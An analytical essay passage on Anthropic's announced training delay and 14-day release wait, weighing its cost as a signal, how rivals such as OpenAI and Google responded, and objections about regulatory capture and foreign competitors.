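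Courts could take up the practice even if Congress does not. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Under Learned Hand's reasoning about the tugs' radios, someone harmed by a rival's model might point to Anthropic's two-week wait as an easy precaution that the rival skipped. The claimant would still have to show that the wait would have prevented the harm.

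Amodei published his proposal less than a month after the American midterm elections. Johnson reports that a backlash against AI played a large part in those elections. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had said in September that AI regulation would be a priority for a new Democratic majority. President Trump was sceptical of slowing down, and a bill would need his signature unless Congress overrode his veto.

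### What the delay cost

Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, Anthropic risked nearly half of a typical lead. If its pace has really doubled, six weeks of work produces about as much as twelve did a year earlier.

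In a note to the essay, Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing during the six-week pause and would recover some of the lost time, though by no means all of it. When pretraining begins in January, Anthropic may therefore start with better methods than it would have used in November.

Anthropic had also already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to teams for safety, monitoring and security, and *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that more than 100 others had yet to move. Anthropic reported fixing over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. The transfers make the sacrifice more believable because those engineers are not building the next model. But Anthropic benefits directly from better security, because a thief could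 otherwise give its most valuable product to a competitor. The part of the delay spent on security therefore belongs under D in the break-even rule.

The delay did not appear to hurt Anthropic's share price. The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but on 30 November they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. The same day, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, a type of encryption behind two major standards. Business Standard's account of that finding suggests another reason investors may have bought the shares. Most of the cost of the delay would come later, if customers left because the next model was late.

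The strength of the November delay as a costly signal depends on the loss Anthropic expected when it decided to wait. Anthropic could not have counted on a rise of 15.9%, but it could reasonably have expected some goodwill, especially from politicians who were about to write rules for it. The delay is therefore a stronger signal than a statement of concern, but a weaker one than "six weeks behind in a race of months" suggests. Still, it went further than Anthropic's February policy, which made no general promise to stop alone in a close race.

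Outsiders also cannot tell whether the training run would have been ready in November. METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and the consulting firm Accenture had evaluators inside the company by the time of the essay. If one of them confirmed that the computers, data and staff had been ready, rivals would have much better evidence that the pause was a sacrifice.

A delay that turns out to do a company little harm can still influence others, because it shows them that they could delay without much harm too. Amodei relies on this in what he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic,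 and so mislead its competitors about how much the practice matters. A rival that copies a practice to attract recruits or please investors does not need to believe that Anthropic was sincere, and may drop the practice once recruits and investors lose interest.

### Who followed

The clearest case of influence is OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Within hours of the September essay, Altman wrote that admitting them was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same, according to La Tercera's *OpenAI congela su salida a bolsa* (2026). He named Amodei and adopted a specific measure, but he also wrote that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, so he may have needed little persuading. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that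 neither man fully endorsed the plan.

Keeping the promise has been harder. Mowshowitz calls it an excellent commitment that "has not entirely survived contact with reality". Both companies have let evaluators in, but neither has given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. METR still examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and published its finding that the company's development had sped up. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because it was asking everyone to slow down.

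On 29 September, 17 days after the first essay, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The resemblance is loose, since an external auditor need not work on site, and none of those provisions requires a company to wait. OpenAI had paused its training days earlier, which gave the government and the other companies another reason to act.

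OpenAI published Altman and Brockman's statement on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release and a few hours after Amodei's essay. OpenAI may have hurried the statement because of that essay, but it had not taken the main idea from there. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the proposal built on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published on 22 November. On 4 November, Altman had already written that the need for human control should constrain AI progress.

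The details differ too. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI can surpass people, and developers could raise these limits as safeguards and human abilities improve. To pass the first limit, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor what its models do. They propose to measure progress partly by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model better predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

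Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limits. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's proposal contains no 14-day wait and gives government no particular role. If OpenAI had copied Anthropic, it would probably have included some of those details. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common scale, so the borrowing may go both ways.

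Anthropic may also have followed OpenAI in holding back releases. When OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to reciprocate by withholding its most capable new models until about the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic had paused its general releases by 30 November, but it attributed the pause to the state of its misuse classifiers.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. These releases came before Anthropic announced its November delay, so they show only that the September essay had not slowed Google. Companies that break a norm tend to explain themselves, but Google advertised its ranking, which suggests that it did not see itself as breaking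 one. Google was aware of the issue, since one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

Those calling for restraint did not slow down at once either. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models after the September appeals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could adopt a common waiting period, but Google's participation shows more willingness to discuss standards than to wait.

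It is too early to know whether any of these practices would outlast Anthropic's commitment. Anthropic can end the pretraining delay in January, and nobody else has had much time to copy the 14-day wait.

### Is 14 days worth anything?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that the offer was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing to 50 km/h, but after the second essay he revised this to 85, and he thinks the driver has to stop.

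He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control of the process. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days. He calls this optimistic, because it assumes no progress during the waits and because fewer than six generations may be left. By the formula above, the total gain would be about 14 days if each new model made research 1.2 times as fast, and 42 if it doubled the speed. Even the legal wait that Amodei wants would gain at most 360 to 540 days over six generations.

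Häggström also objects to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. This puts him on the side of those who think AI companies should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against the idea in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, criticised Alexander's argument.

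Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step, and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could be made safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would notice if he were wrong.

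Häggström is right about the size of the delay. Whether Anthropic should stop altogether depends largely on what its competitors would do next. If they are a few months behind and would carry on, stopping would give the world a few more months, but Anthropic would then lose its influence over what followed. If the shock of Anthropic stopping led other companies or governments to stop too, the world could gain far more than 84 days. Neither side can reliably estimate the chance of that, which is the same quantity, p1 − p0, that determines whether any norm-setting delay is worthwhile.

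### Incumbents and rivals abroad

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules for frontier developers would let the companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" write them and then keep others out. He adds that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, giving critics more material. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

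The economist Alex Tabarrok replied, according to UA.News, that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate over AI rules is public. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and wants to keep the right to sue, which an established company would not ask for if it only wanted protection. The waiting period would fall hardest on whoever had the best model, because it would give competitors time to catch up.

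That reply works less well for the rest of the package. Audits, risk reports and resident evaluators cost roughly as much for a newcomer at the frontier as for Anthropic, which has far more revenue to pay for them. Large companies can also satisfy a reporting rule without changing much. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. Le Pogam's worry about officials is also plausible, since the Commerce Department effectively shut down Anthropic's best models in June over a jailbreak the company considered minor.

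Others object that foreign developers will not wait. A Freedom Bunker writer remarked sarcastically that China would surely slow down too. Amodei answers that the United States can slow China by measures such as restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models, and that the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also supports negotiations, and praised the White House for arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

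Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Anthropic were the leader and made up none of the time. A single 14-day wait would use up less than a tenth, even if all research stopped. A 90-day wait for every new model could use up much more. If each model made research 1.2 times as fast, each wait would shorten the lead by about 15 days, and the country could wait several times without losing it. If each model made research five times as fast, three waits would shorten the lead by 216 days, which is more than six months. The objection about foreign rivals is therefore weak against the rule Anthropic has adopted, but it is strongest against the rule Amodei wants once automation reaches the stage he most fears.
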